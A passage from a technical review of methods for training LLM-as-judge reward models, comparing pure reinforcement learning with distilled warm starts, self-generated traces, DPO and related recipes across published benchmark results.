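| Pure RL, rewarded only for ranking and format | 75.8 | 70.4 |

Pure RL worked even at 3 billion parameters and beat fine-tuning at both sizes, though the last row suggests that the reward explains much of the lead. Without the reward for matching GPT-4's scores and the gap between those scores, the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 lead over fine-tuning shrinks from 7.1 points to 2.4. The reward in that row is the closest to J1's correctness reward.

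Reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning also depends on who labelled the test set. On JudgeLM's test set, which GPT-4 labelled along with the training data, the fine-tuned and pure RL versions of the smaller model agreed with GPT-4 83.6% and 83.7% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 82.0% and 83.7%. Fine-tuning seems to have been enough to reproduce GPT-4's preferences, while reinforcement learning matched human preferences better.

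Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning. They sorted the PandaLM questions into five categories and estimated how many in each needed reasoning to judge. Fine-tuning helped least in the categories that needed the most reasoning, while reinforcement learning helped most there. Five data points are weak evidence, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it measures the gain from reinforcement learning against the fine-tuned or the untrained model.

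Longer reasoning did not make the difference. The judges' outputs grew longer during training without any incentive to do so. Adding a small bonus for reasoning of more than 120 tokens, along with a penalty for hitting the length limit, lowered F1 from 75.1 to 71.3 and left agreement unchanged.

These results come from easier comparisons than J1's. In one example, the judge must choose between a vague, repetitive paragraph on American history and a list of 14 dated events. A 3-billion-parameter model can learn to choose the list but might still perform near chance on graduate-level science.

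### Verdicts that change with the order

J1 trains on every pair in both orders, and some versions earn a reward only when both verdicts are right. Even so, on the PPE pairs with a correct answer, the 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict in 21.9% of cases when the two responses swapped places. It was right about 73% of the time in a single order, but right in both orders only 61.2% of the time.

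Position bias is hard to train away partly because GRPO compares traces only within a group. Suppose a judge always chooses the first response. Every trace in a group earns the reward if the better response comes first, and none does if it comes second. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the bias survives. Requiring correct verdicts in both orders doesn't help, because this judge never meets that condition and its rewards are again all equal. Real judges are less rigid, but the training signal against position bias weakens as their verdicts depend more on position.

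Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, changed the training algorithm to make judges robust to the order of the responses. The name of their version, Equivalent Initial State GRPO, suggests that it treats the two orders of a pair as the same starting state. If traces from both orders were scored as one group, the judge in the example would receive positive advantages in one order and negative ones in the other, so training would encourage it to read the responses. Their 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% and the next best small judge by 9%. It also matched or exceeded larger judges trained with ordinary GRPO on JudgeBench and on their own benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench.

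Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that avoids order bias by seeing one response at a time and scoring it from 0 to 10. They kept the same training pairs and rewarded the judge when it gave the preferred response the higher score. At 70 billion parameters, this judge ranked 65.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 61.2% for the pairwise judge, which had to be right in both orders. However, the single-response judge gave both responses the same score in 13.7% of cases.

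### Newer and smaller checkpoints

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) applies pure RL to stronger instruction models as a baseline. It uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 81.9 on RM-Bench, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct reached 85.8. The 4B model is half the size of J1's small Llama judge and scores 8.5 points higher. The newer starting model probably accounts for much of that difference, although the training data also differ.

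The same experiments suggest that the verdict alone gives a small model little information to learn from. The paper's own method also trains the judge on written reasons for each preference, which contain more information than whether its verdict was right. At 4 billion parameters, the best version of the method scored 84.7 on RM-Bench, 2.8 points above pure RL. With the larger model, the basic version scored 85.5, no better than pure RL, and it scored 6 points lower than pure RL on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2. The method also needs a source of written reasons, so it loses some of the independence that makes pure RL attractive.

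Some gaps in a judge's knowledge may be impossible to close with any reward based on verdicts, because more careful reasoning does not supply a local fact that a small model never learned. *MENLO* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges to rate how natural responses sound to native speakers in 47 languages. It then used a 4-billion-parameter judge as the reward for training another model, but left out questions of local factual accuracy because they were still hard for the judges.

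### The case for pure RL, and the run that J1 lacks

Reinforcement learning alone appeals to developers mainly because it requires no access to a stronger reasoning model and no pipeline for collecting, filtering and repairing its traces. The judge also has no teacher's style to copy, and copying one can hurt performance. In *Think-J*, a Llama judge did worse after a warm start on full DeepSeek-R1 traces than without a warm start. Other models can still help create the training data, but they do not show the judge how to reason. For example, a model writes J1's rejected chat responses, and GPT-4 scores JudgeLRM's examples.

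Pure RL can also work with little data. Whitehouse and colleagues compare J1, which they trained on 22,000 pairs, with DeepSeek-GRM-27B, an earlier judge that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 1.27 million examples before reinforcement learning on 237,000. On the PPE pairs with a correct answer, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 59.8 and the 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 59.2. The base models differ, so the comparison cannot measure the value of the extra data, but it does show that this level of accuracy does not require a very large fine-tuning set.

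Whitehouse and colleagues compare J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained offline on the same pairs, and with R1-Distill-Llama models, which had learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 but had not been trained as judges. They do not compare it with a judge that first imitated a teacher's judging traces and then went through J1's reinforcement learning, so their results don't establish that J1 is better off without a teacher.

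The missing experiment would be simple to set up. In one run, a strong teacher would judge a few thousand of the 22,000 pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would learn to imitate its traces before reinforcement learning with J1's prompt, reward and remaining pairs. A second run would skip the imitation and keep everything else the same. Each run would need several repeats to separate a real effect from chance. The science and programming pairs would be the most informative test, because J1's small judge has the most room to improve there.

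*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIR-Judge, a judge that can write and run code while comparing responses. Its developers trained one version with repeated rounds of reinforcement learning and no distillation, and another with a small amount of distilled data. At 4 billion parameters, the version without distillation scored 1.2% higher.

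## Does distilling first beat reinforcement learning alone from the same model?

J1 does not test a distilled warm start, but other groups have trained judges with and without one from the same checkpoint. When Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, their largest instruction checkpoint, the warm start added 0.6 points on RewardBench. In other direct comparisons, its effect ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3.

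### The RM-R1 ablation

Chen and colleagues built their recipe in steps. The simplest version applied reinforcement learning with a short prompt instructing the judge to compare the responses, ignore their length and give a verdict. The next version used a prompt that required a weighted rubric on every task, and the third used the full RM-R1 prompt, which has the judge sort tasks into reasoning and chat. The final version kept that prompt and added fine-tuning on the teachers' 8,700 traces before reinforcement learning.

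| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Pure RL, short prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Pure RL, rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Pure RL, rubrics and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distilled warm start, then the same | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

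The full recipe gained 5.6 points on this benchmark. Pure RL with the short prompt contributed 3.7 points, the two prompt changes added 1.3, and the warm start added 0.6 using 8,700 traces from Claude and o3. The prompt changes therefore added about twice as much as the warm start.

Chen and colleagues instead conclude from the table that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. They describe its gains on hard chat and reasoning as slight, but those gains were 7.2 and 8.1 points, the two largest changes between neighbouring rows. The main weakness of pure RL was in the Chat category, where it made the model worse.

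They also write that distillation improves performance "across all axes". It does compared with the short-prompt judge, which had neither the warm start nor the better prompt. The judge that used the same prompt is a fairer comparison, and it scored 96.3 on Reasoning, while the distilled judge scored 95.2.

### Where the 0.6 points come from

The warm start raised scores by 3.0 points in Chat, 0.5 in Chat Hard and 0.3 in Safety, but lowered them by 1.1 in Reasoning. (These changes average 0.7 because the category scores in the task-sorting row average 90.7, not the printed 90.8.) The average gain comes entirely from Chat, since the changes in the other three categories average −0.1.

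Chat is also the smallest category in *RewardBench*, with 358 pairs, compared with 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. The 3.0-point gain in Chat is about 11 pairs, and the gains in Chat Hard and Safety are about two pairs each. The loss in Reasoning is between 10 and 22 pairs, depending on how it splits between mathematics (447 pairs) and code (984 pairs), which the benchmark weights equally. The two judges therefore got nearly the same number of the 2,985 pairs right. The average rises because Chat has 12% of the pairs but counts for a quarter of the score.

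Most Chat pairs are also easy because they compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. In 100 of them, the judge has to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answer to one from Alpaca 7B, an early chat model. The untrained Qwen model already scored 95.8 in this category, so the warm start mostly recovered the points lost with reinforcement learning alone.

This doesn't fit well with Chen and colleagues' reason for using a teacher, which is that a model trained by reinforcement learning alone often fails to discover good rubrics for chat tasks. Better rubrics should matter most in Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and responses to subtly different instructions, but the warm start gained only two pairs there.

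A standard error shows how much weight 0.6 points can bear. For a category with $n$ pairs and accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the full RM-R1 judge, this gives 1.1 points in Chat, 1.8 in Chat Hard and 1.0 in Safety. Reasoning comes to 0.6 once mathematics and code have equal weight. The standard error of the four-category average is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{1.1^2 + 1.8^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.6.$$

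If the two RM-R1 judges' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.8. The standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both judges saw the same pairs, but chance could still easily produce a difference of 0.6.

Scores can also vary by chance from one training run to another. Chen and colleagues report one score per setting and mention no repeated runs. If the unexplained 1.4-point drop between J1 variants was due to chance, a 0.6-point gap between two single runs could be too.

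The two runs may also have differed in their rewards. Chen and colleagues describe the pure RL setting as giving one point for a correct verdict and one for correct formatting, while RM-R1 used only the verdict reward. This probably matters little, because GRPO cancels any point that all seven traces earn, so the extra point can affect training only while the judge still makes formatting errors.

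Finally, the ablation covers only the 32-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues expect pure RL to have the most trouble in smaller models, so they tested their explanation where they would expect the smallest effect. They also trained the 14-billion-parameter model from both starts, but they compare only its training curves and an example of its judgements, not its benchmark scores. A warm start could help more at 7 or 14 billion parameters, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

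### A benchmark that barely separates the recipes

Chen and colleagues' other ablation, also on the 32-billion-parameter model, compares training on reasoning traces with training on verdicts alone. Its results suggest that RewardBench was a poor choice for measuring the effect of the warm start.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
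| Teacher traces, then verdicts only on all data | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Teacher traces, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Teacher traces alone, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

A judge trained to output verdicts without analysis scored 90.9 on RewardBench, half a point below the full recipe and level with pure RL. On RMB, the same judge trailed the full recipe by 7.1 points. RewardBench scores barely differ between a judge that reasons and one that doesn't, so they are unlikely to reveal a modest difference in how two judges learned to reason.

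Training the distilled model on verdicts alone lowered its RMB score from 72.0 to 65.4, so the benefit of teacher traces on that benchmark was easy to lose. The reinforcement learning stage was therefore more useful than its one-point gain suggests, because it trained the judge on about 64,000 more pairs without destroying the reasoning learned from its teachers.

Chen and colleagues give no pure RL score for RMB or RM-Bench. The warm start would add about 7 points on RMB if pure RL performed like verdict-only training there, but almost nothing if RL can produce equally good analyses without distillation. RMB has more than 25,000 test instances, so sampling error would obscure the difference much less than on RewardBench. Testing the existing pure RL judge on RMB would need no further training.

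Together, the two ablations also allow a comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning, separately and combined, on RewardBench.

| | No reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher traces | 85.8 | 90.8 |
| Teacher traces | 89.0 | 91.4 |

Imitation alone added 3.2 points, but it added only 0.6 when reinforcement learning followed. Reinforcement learning added 5.0 points alone and 2.4 after imitation. The two methods therefore seem to teach largely the same skills, at least among those RewardBench measures. The untrained model may have used a different prompt, in which case some of the 3.2 points would come from the prompt.

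### TIR-Judge with and without a teacher

The other detailed comparison is of TIR-Judge, the code-running judge from *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, a user asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge writes code to count the Os and check the capitals. It finds that the first response has 58 Os and the second has 60, but only the first is entirely in capitals, so it chooses the first. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge counts without code, gets 23 and 20, and chooses the wrong response.

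TIR-Judge's developers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on about 26,000 preference pairs. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict if its format and code were also acceptable, 0.1 for a correct verdict if they weren't, and 0 for a wrong verdict. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, it received the full reward only if it ran no code.

TIR-Judge-Distill had a conventional warm start. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs with access to a code interpreter, and the developers kept about 10,000 traces that reached the right verdict. They trained the student to imitate these traces before reinforcement learning.

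TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher, but it wasn't trained by reinforcement learning alone, because it had a warm start on traces generated by an earlier version of itself. The developers first applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model. They then sampled four traces per prompt from the resulting model and discarded any with a wrong verdict, bad formatting or code errors. They kept one remaining trace per prompt, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They fine-tuned the original model on these traces, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle.

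Comparing the two versions tests whether the warm-start traces have to come from a stronger model, but not what would happen without a warm start. The developers do plot the judge's accuracy after its initial round of direct reinforcement learning. They write that applying reinforcement learning directly often gives suboptimal results, and that the later cycles raised accuracy further. Fine-tuning on self-generated traces without reinforcement learning gave only modest gains.

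The table below shows the distilled version's score minus the score of the version without a teacher, so a positive number means the teacher helped. The developers tested each judge on scoring one response at a time and on comparing two.

| Benchmark | 4B, single responses | 8B, single responses | 4B, pairs | 8B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, pairs with a correct answer | −3.9 | +0.7 | −5.0 | −2.7 |
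| IFBench (following instructions) | −0.1 | +1.6 | +3.4 | +5.4 |
| CodeJudgeBench (code) | −1.6 | +1.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| RewardBench | −0.7 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| RM-Bench | −0.9 | +0.4 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| JudgeBench | −3.7 | +0.7 | −3.2 | +0.6 |
| Mean | −1.8 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +0.2 |

At 4 billion parameters, the judge trained without a teacher, TIR-Judge-Zero, did better both at comparing pairs of responses and at scoring single responses. Its mean gain on pairs is close to the developers' figure of 1.2%. At 8 billion parameters, the teacher helped slightly on average. The developers write that TIR-Judge-Zero won on four of six benchmarks when scoring single responses, but their results show six wins at 4B and one at 8B.

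A further test used RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses. The version trained without a teacher scored 1.0 point higher at 4B and 1.8 points higher at 8B. These averages include much larger differences in both directions.

| RewardBench 2 category | 4B, distilled | 4B, no teacher | 8B, distilled | 8B, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 55.0 | 47.5 | 58.1 | 45.6 |
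| Mathematics | 78.1 | 86.4 | 72.7 | 84.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 55.8 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 |
| Focus | 75.0 | 85.2 | 81.4 | 89.5 |
| Safety | 73.1 | 62.9 | 82.0 | 82.7 |

Distilling from the teacher raised scores on precise instructions by 7.5 and 12.5 points and lowered them in mathematics by 8.3 and 11.4. Pairwise comparisons on other benchmarks show the same split. The distilled judges did better on IFBench at both sizes, but they scored 4.6 and 3.6 points lower on PPE's mathematics pairs and 6.0 and 4.4 lower on its exam questions. In RM-R1, the warm start also helped in chat but lowered the reasoning score by 1.1 points. That loss would mean little by itself, but it is in the same direction as TIR-Judge's larger losses.

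One possible explanation, that a distilled judge ends up close to its teacher's level, fits the results for mathematics but not for short programs. If it were right, distillation would help only where the teacher is stronger than the student would otherwise become. On PPE's mathematics pairs, Gemini with code scored 87.5, the distilled judges 88.7 and 90.4, and the judges trained without a teacher 93.3 and 94.0. On short programs, Gemini scored 85.2, far above every TIR-Judge, yet the distilled versions still scored about 6 points lower than those trained without a teacher.

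The comparison favours the teacherless version, TIR-Judge-Zero. It went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and its developers selected the best checkpoint after each round using held-out data. The distilled version had one fine-tuning stage followed by reinforcement learning, so some of Zero's advantage could come from longer training. A fairer comparison would put the distilled judge through the same rounds after fine-tuning.

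Extra training may also explain why the teacherless judge made fewer syntax errors. At 8 billion parameters, 1.2% of its code had them, compared with 3.65% for the distilled judge and 4.95% for the untrained model. Even so, the result suggests that a small model can learn an unfamiliar way of judging without a teacher. Running code was new to these judges, and they learned it from their own successful attempts.

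### Smaller models and multimodal judges

Huang and colleagues' *Think-J* comes closer to testing pure RL, because one of its Llama judges had no warm start before GRPO. Compared with that judge, a warm start on DeepSeek-R1's full traces lowered the RewardBench score by 2.1 points, while a warm start on its explanations alone raised it by 3.3. A score near 80 has a standard error of roughly 0.8, so the loss could be chance, but the gain is less likely to be. The 5.4-point difference between the two kinds of trace is far beyond sampling error, so for this model the form of the teacher's text mattered more than whether there was a teacher.

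The evidence from image and video judges is less direct. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward-Think to judge generated images and videos, as well as answers to questions about images and videos. They started from UnifiedReward, which could already judge all of these but wrote little or no reasoning. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning traces for 5,000 pairs of generated images. The model then judged a much larger mixed dataset. They fine-tuned it on the traces that reached correct verdicts and used the examples it got wrong for GRPO.

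| Stage | Image understanding | Image generation | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| After GPT-4o's traces | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| After its own correct traces | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 |
| After GRPO | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 |

The image understanding score is overall accuracy on VLRewardBench, and the other two are accuracy on GenAI-Bench, excluding ties. Imitating GPT-4o lowered all three. Even the image generation score fell by 2.3 points, although that was the only task the teacher's traces covered. Wang and colleagues conclude that this stage teaches the model the format of long reasoning, but that the model still has trouble judging accurately.

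A drop at this point doesn't prove that the warm start was a mistake. The traces may have lowered accuracy at first but made the later stages more effective. To test this, Wang and colleagues would have needed a run with written reasoning but without GPT-4o's traces. Their alternative run, in the last row, omitted both. Its lower scores show that reasoning helped, but not how much the traces contributed.

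*Think, then Score* (2026) reports a run of its video judge, DeScore, without the preliminary stage. With reinforcement learning alone, DeScore performed respectably across benchmarks, though slightly below the default recipe. But DeScore uses a separate module, apart from its written reasoning, to produce the score. The preliminary stage is "discriminative", so it seems to train this module as well as the reasoning, which means the small gain can't be credited to imitation alone.

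When DeScore's developers dropped the second training objective and used only the GRPO loss, accuracy on VideoGen-Bench fell from 76.8% to 64.8%. They attribute the fall to neglect of the scoring module. A judge that writes its verdict as text has no separate scoring module, so this drop is not evidence about pure RL in the judges described above.

Some developers choose a warm start because reinforcement learning alone failed in early trials. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) describes a model that judges search results on the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. The model is prompted to reason in three steps and give an intermediate score after each. In preliminary experiments without distillation, its reasoning was unstable and it often failed to follow the steps. The developers therefore fine-tuned it on traces from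 stronger models, keeping only those that ended with the correct relevance label.

This is an observation from development and doesn't measure a difference in accuracy, but it suggests that a teacher can help when a model rarely completes the required steps. Imitation can then give reinforcement learning completed attempts to reward. Other models can already complete the steps. When given the same tools as TIR-Judge, the untrained Qwen3-8B made formatting errors less than 1% of the time.

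### The size and sign of the effect

The table below lists the numerical comparisons in which both judges started from the same checkpoint. The TIR-Judge scores are averages over the six benchmarks above.

| Judge | Starting model | Teacher | Alternative to the teacher | Benchmark | With teacher | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | Pure RL | RewardBench | 91.4 | 90.8 | +0.6 |
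| Think-J, full traces | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 | Pure RL | RewardBench | 78.7 | 80.8 | −2.1 |
| Think-J, explanations only | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 | Pure RL | RewardBench | 84.1 | 80.8 | +3.3 |
| TIR-Judge, single responses | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own traces and repeated RL | Six benchmarks | 67.8 | 69.6 | −1.8 |
| TIR-Judge, single responses | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own traces and repeated RL | Six benchmarks | 71.2 | 70.5 | +0.7 |
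| TIR-Judge, pairs | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own traces and repeated RL | Six benchmarks | 75.2 | 76.4 | −1.3 |
| TIR-Judge, pairs | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own traces and repeated RL | Six benchmarks | 76.7 | 76.5 | +0.2 |

For the Qwen models, the average effect of a teacher ranges from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The only clear gain in the table is for the older Llama model, and only with shortened traces. These results support a distilled warm start much less than its popularity suggests, but they don't show that teachers are useless. An average near zero can combine a large gain on precise instructions with a large loss in mathematics, as it did for TIR-Judge. For a developer who wants a judge for one of these tasks, the result on that task matters more than the average.

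The effect of model size is unclear. Chen and colleagues expect small models to benefit most from a teacher, but the 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge benefited less than the 8-billion-parameter one. Those two models differ in more than size, and each was compared with a self-generated warm start rather than RL alone. No study in this table compared distilling first with RL alone at several sizes of the same model family.

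When Chen and colleagues held the model and prompt fixed, at 32 billion parameters on RewardBench, distilling first added 0.6 points. Comparisons across papers can make the effect look far larger. In their main results, their 7-billion-parameter judge with a distilled warm start averages 73.9 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while JudgeLRM, trained with RL alone, averages 64.3. But the two judges also learned from different data with different rewards, so the 9.6-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

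## Can a judge write its own warm-start traces?

A judge can write its own warm-start traces, as TIR-Judge's teacherless version showed. In rejection sampling, developers train a model on only the traces it wrote that reached the right verdict. Some developers do this before reinforcement learning, and others do it in place of reinforcement learning.

### What the filter removes

Suppose a model judges a certain pair correctly 60% of the time, and a developer samples eight traces, typically getting five right verdicts and three wrong ones. The developer discards the three wrong traces and fine-tunes the model on one or all of the others. GRPO would use all eight, with an advantage of +0.77 for each right trace and −1.29 for each wrong one. Filtered fine-tuning makes the right traces more probable but never trains directly against the wrong ones.

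The developer loses the pair only if all eight verdicts are wrong, which has a probability of $0.4^8$, or about 1 in 1,500. Some recipes also drop a pair as too easy if all eight are right, which has a probability of $0.6^8$, or 1.7%, for this pair.

| Chance that one trace is right | All eight wrong, pair dropped | All eight right, pair dropped as too easy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | under 0.01% |
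| 20% | 17% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| 80% | under 0.01% | 17% |
| 95% | under 0.01% | 66% |

The basic filter therefore keeps nearly every pair the model is unsure about and removes those the model consistently gets wrong. Like the filters for teachers' traces, it discards hard comparisons along with bad labels.

The filter also lets lucky guesses through. Suppose the model's 60% success rate comes from a sound analysis in 20% of traces and a coin flip in the other 80%. Half of the coin flips succeed, so only a third of the surviving traces contain a sound analysis. That is better than the original fifth, but sampling more traces would not raise the share further.

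### DeepSeek-GRM and its borrowed traces

Liu, Wang and colleagues used this kind of filter to train DeepSeek-GRM (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). The judge writes principles suited to the request, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

In the first training stage, rejective fine-tuning, a model judged each example three times, and Liu and colleagues kept a trace only if it gave the best response the highest score. They dropped examples that the model got right all three times. Because the model often failed on the harder examples, they also sampled one trace per example with the best response named in the prompt. These "hinted" traces sometimes cut the critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

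The main judge started from Google's Gemma-2-27B, but its traces came from DeepSeek-V2.5, a model with 236 billion parameters, so its warm start was distilled rather than self-generated. A larger version built on DeepSeek-V2.5 comes closer to learning from its own traces. After fine-tuning on 50,000 traces without reinforcement learning, it scored 85.3 on RewardBench, compared with a published 81.5 for DeepSeek-V2.5. The two scores may come from different prompts.

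Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter judge on 186,000 judging traces and 1.07 million general instruction examples. They then ran GRPO with four traces per prompt and a reward of +1 or −1. Instead of a format reward, they used a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model to preserve the format. The penalty's coefficient was 0.08, 80 times RM-R1's. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some benchmark categories. The fine-tuning took 19.2 hours and the reinforcement learning took 15.6.

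The ablation separates the two stages. Every model in it had general instruction training, so the run without judging traces counts as pure RL. Scores are averages over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE.

| | No reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No judging traces | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Filtered judging traces | 68.8 | 69.9 |

In DeepSeek-GRM, the traces added 2.7 points without reinforcement learning and 1.2 with it, so the gains from the two stages partly overlap, as they did in RM-R1. The 1.2 points are an average over four tests, all of which improved: 2.0 on RewardBench, 1.5 on PPE's human preferences, 1.0 on RMB and 0.4 on PPE's pairs with a correct answer.

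The hinted traces also helped somewhat, despite their shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, the judge scored 67.4 with hinted traces alone, 68.0 with ordinary traces alone and 68.8 with both. This is some evidence for RM-R1's decision to have o3 rewrite failed traces with access to the answer.

### EvalPlanner and the use of wrong traces

EvalPlanner learns from its own traces. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it at Meta from Llama instruction checkpoints, a few months before J1 appeared, and describe it in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. For each request, the model writes five evaluation plans without seeing the responses. It then carries out each plan eight times, four for each order of the two responses, which gives 40 traces per pair.

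Saha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on one right trace per pair from a set of 5,000 pairs. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a right trace $y^c$ and a wrong trace $y^r$ for the same input $x$. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^r \mid x)}\right),$$

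where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how far the judge may move from it. The loss falls as the right trace gains probability relative to the wrong one. In the 60% example, suppose the first order gives three right verdicts and one wrong, and the second gives two of each. The plan then yields $3 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 7$ contrasts between right and wrong traces. Filtered fine-tuning would use none of them.

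An ablation on RewardBench shows how much these contrasts matter. Saha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 2,500 mathematics prompts.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0 |
| Verdicts only | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuning on its own right traces | 86.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 90.5 |

Fine-tuning on correct traces gained only 0.6 points over training on verdicts alone, while DPO added another 3.7. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in *Think-J*.

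Having the judge write new traces partway through training also helped. A judge trained with one round of DPO on all 22,000 pairs scored 92.5. When Saha and colleagues instead split the pairs into two rounds and had the partly trained judge write the traces for the second, the score rose to 93.9. Reinforcement learning takes this further, because the judge writes new traces throughout training.

J1 can be compared as an online reinforcement learning method because Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on the same pairs, starting from Llama models of the same sizes. The PPE column covers only pairs with a correct answer.

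| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 52.8 |
| J1, 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 59.2 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 70.2 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 72.8 |

At 70 billion parameters, the two judges are close. EvalPlanner leads by half a point on RewardBench, and J1 leads by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, or about 12 of 350 pairs. At 8 billion, J1 is clearly better, and EvalPlanner does no better on the hardest comparisons than untrained Llama, which scored 32.3 on JudgeBench and averaged 54.7 on the PPE pairs.

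These results favour online training for small judges, but they don't show that a self-generated warm start is harmful, because EvalPlanner and J1 differ in both the warm start and the training that follows it. Running J1's reinforcement learning from EvalPlanner's fine-tuned checkpoint would separate the two effects.

### FARE and filtered fine-tuning at scale

If filtered fine-tuning is weaker than reinforcement learning on the same pairs, more data might make up the difference. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce tried this with 2.5 million examples, more than 100 times as many as J1 used. Their FARE judges compare pairs, rate single responses, find faulty steps in mathematical solutions, and verify answers with or without a reference.

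Xu and colleagues train the judge in large batches. For each example, they have the current judge write four traces, then keep one correct trace at random, or drop the example if all four are wrong. They fine-tune the judge on the traces they kept and use the updated judge for the next batch. They chose this method because a teacher's traces can differ too much from what the student would write, while reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to run on millions of examples.

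FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. FARE-8B started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned on filtered traces from a teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows each judge before and after training on its own traces. When2Call tests whether a judge can tell when a model should use a tool, and ReasoningJudgeBench is the benchmark from *J4R*.

| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE | RM-Bench | When2Call |
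|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B, before | 48.3 | 40.6 | 60.5 | 78.1 | 59.7 |
| FARE-8B, after | 55.7 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| FARE-20B, before | 59.4 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 61.3 |
| FARE-20B, after | 64.3 | 57.1 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 76.7 |

The judges improved on every benchmark, so filtered fine-tuning can keep improving a judge well past a short warm start. The large gains on When2Call are weaker evidence, because the training data included preference pairs from the same source. FARE-20B beats the 70-billion-parameter J1 on JudgeBench, 64.3 to 60.0, but its base model, gpt-oss-20B, already scored 59.4.

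Some of the improvement may have little to do with the traces. Xu and colleagues removed the written analysis from a fixed share of the fine-tuning examples (60% for FARE-20B) and left only the verdict. They also didn't run reinforcement learning on the same data, so FARE shows that this kind of update, which takes less compute, works, but not that it matches GRPO.

### A teacher that scores the student's traces

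On-policy distillation combines the two approaches: the student writes the traces and a teacher scores them token by token. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, applied it to judges. At each token, the student receives the signal

$$a_t = \log q_t - \log p_t,$$

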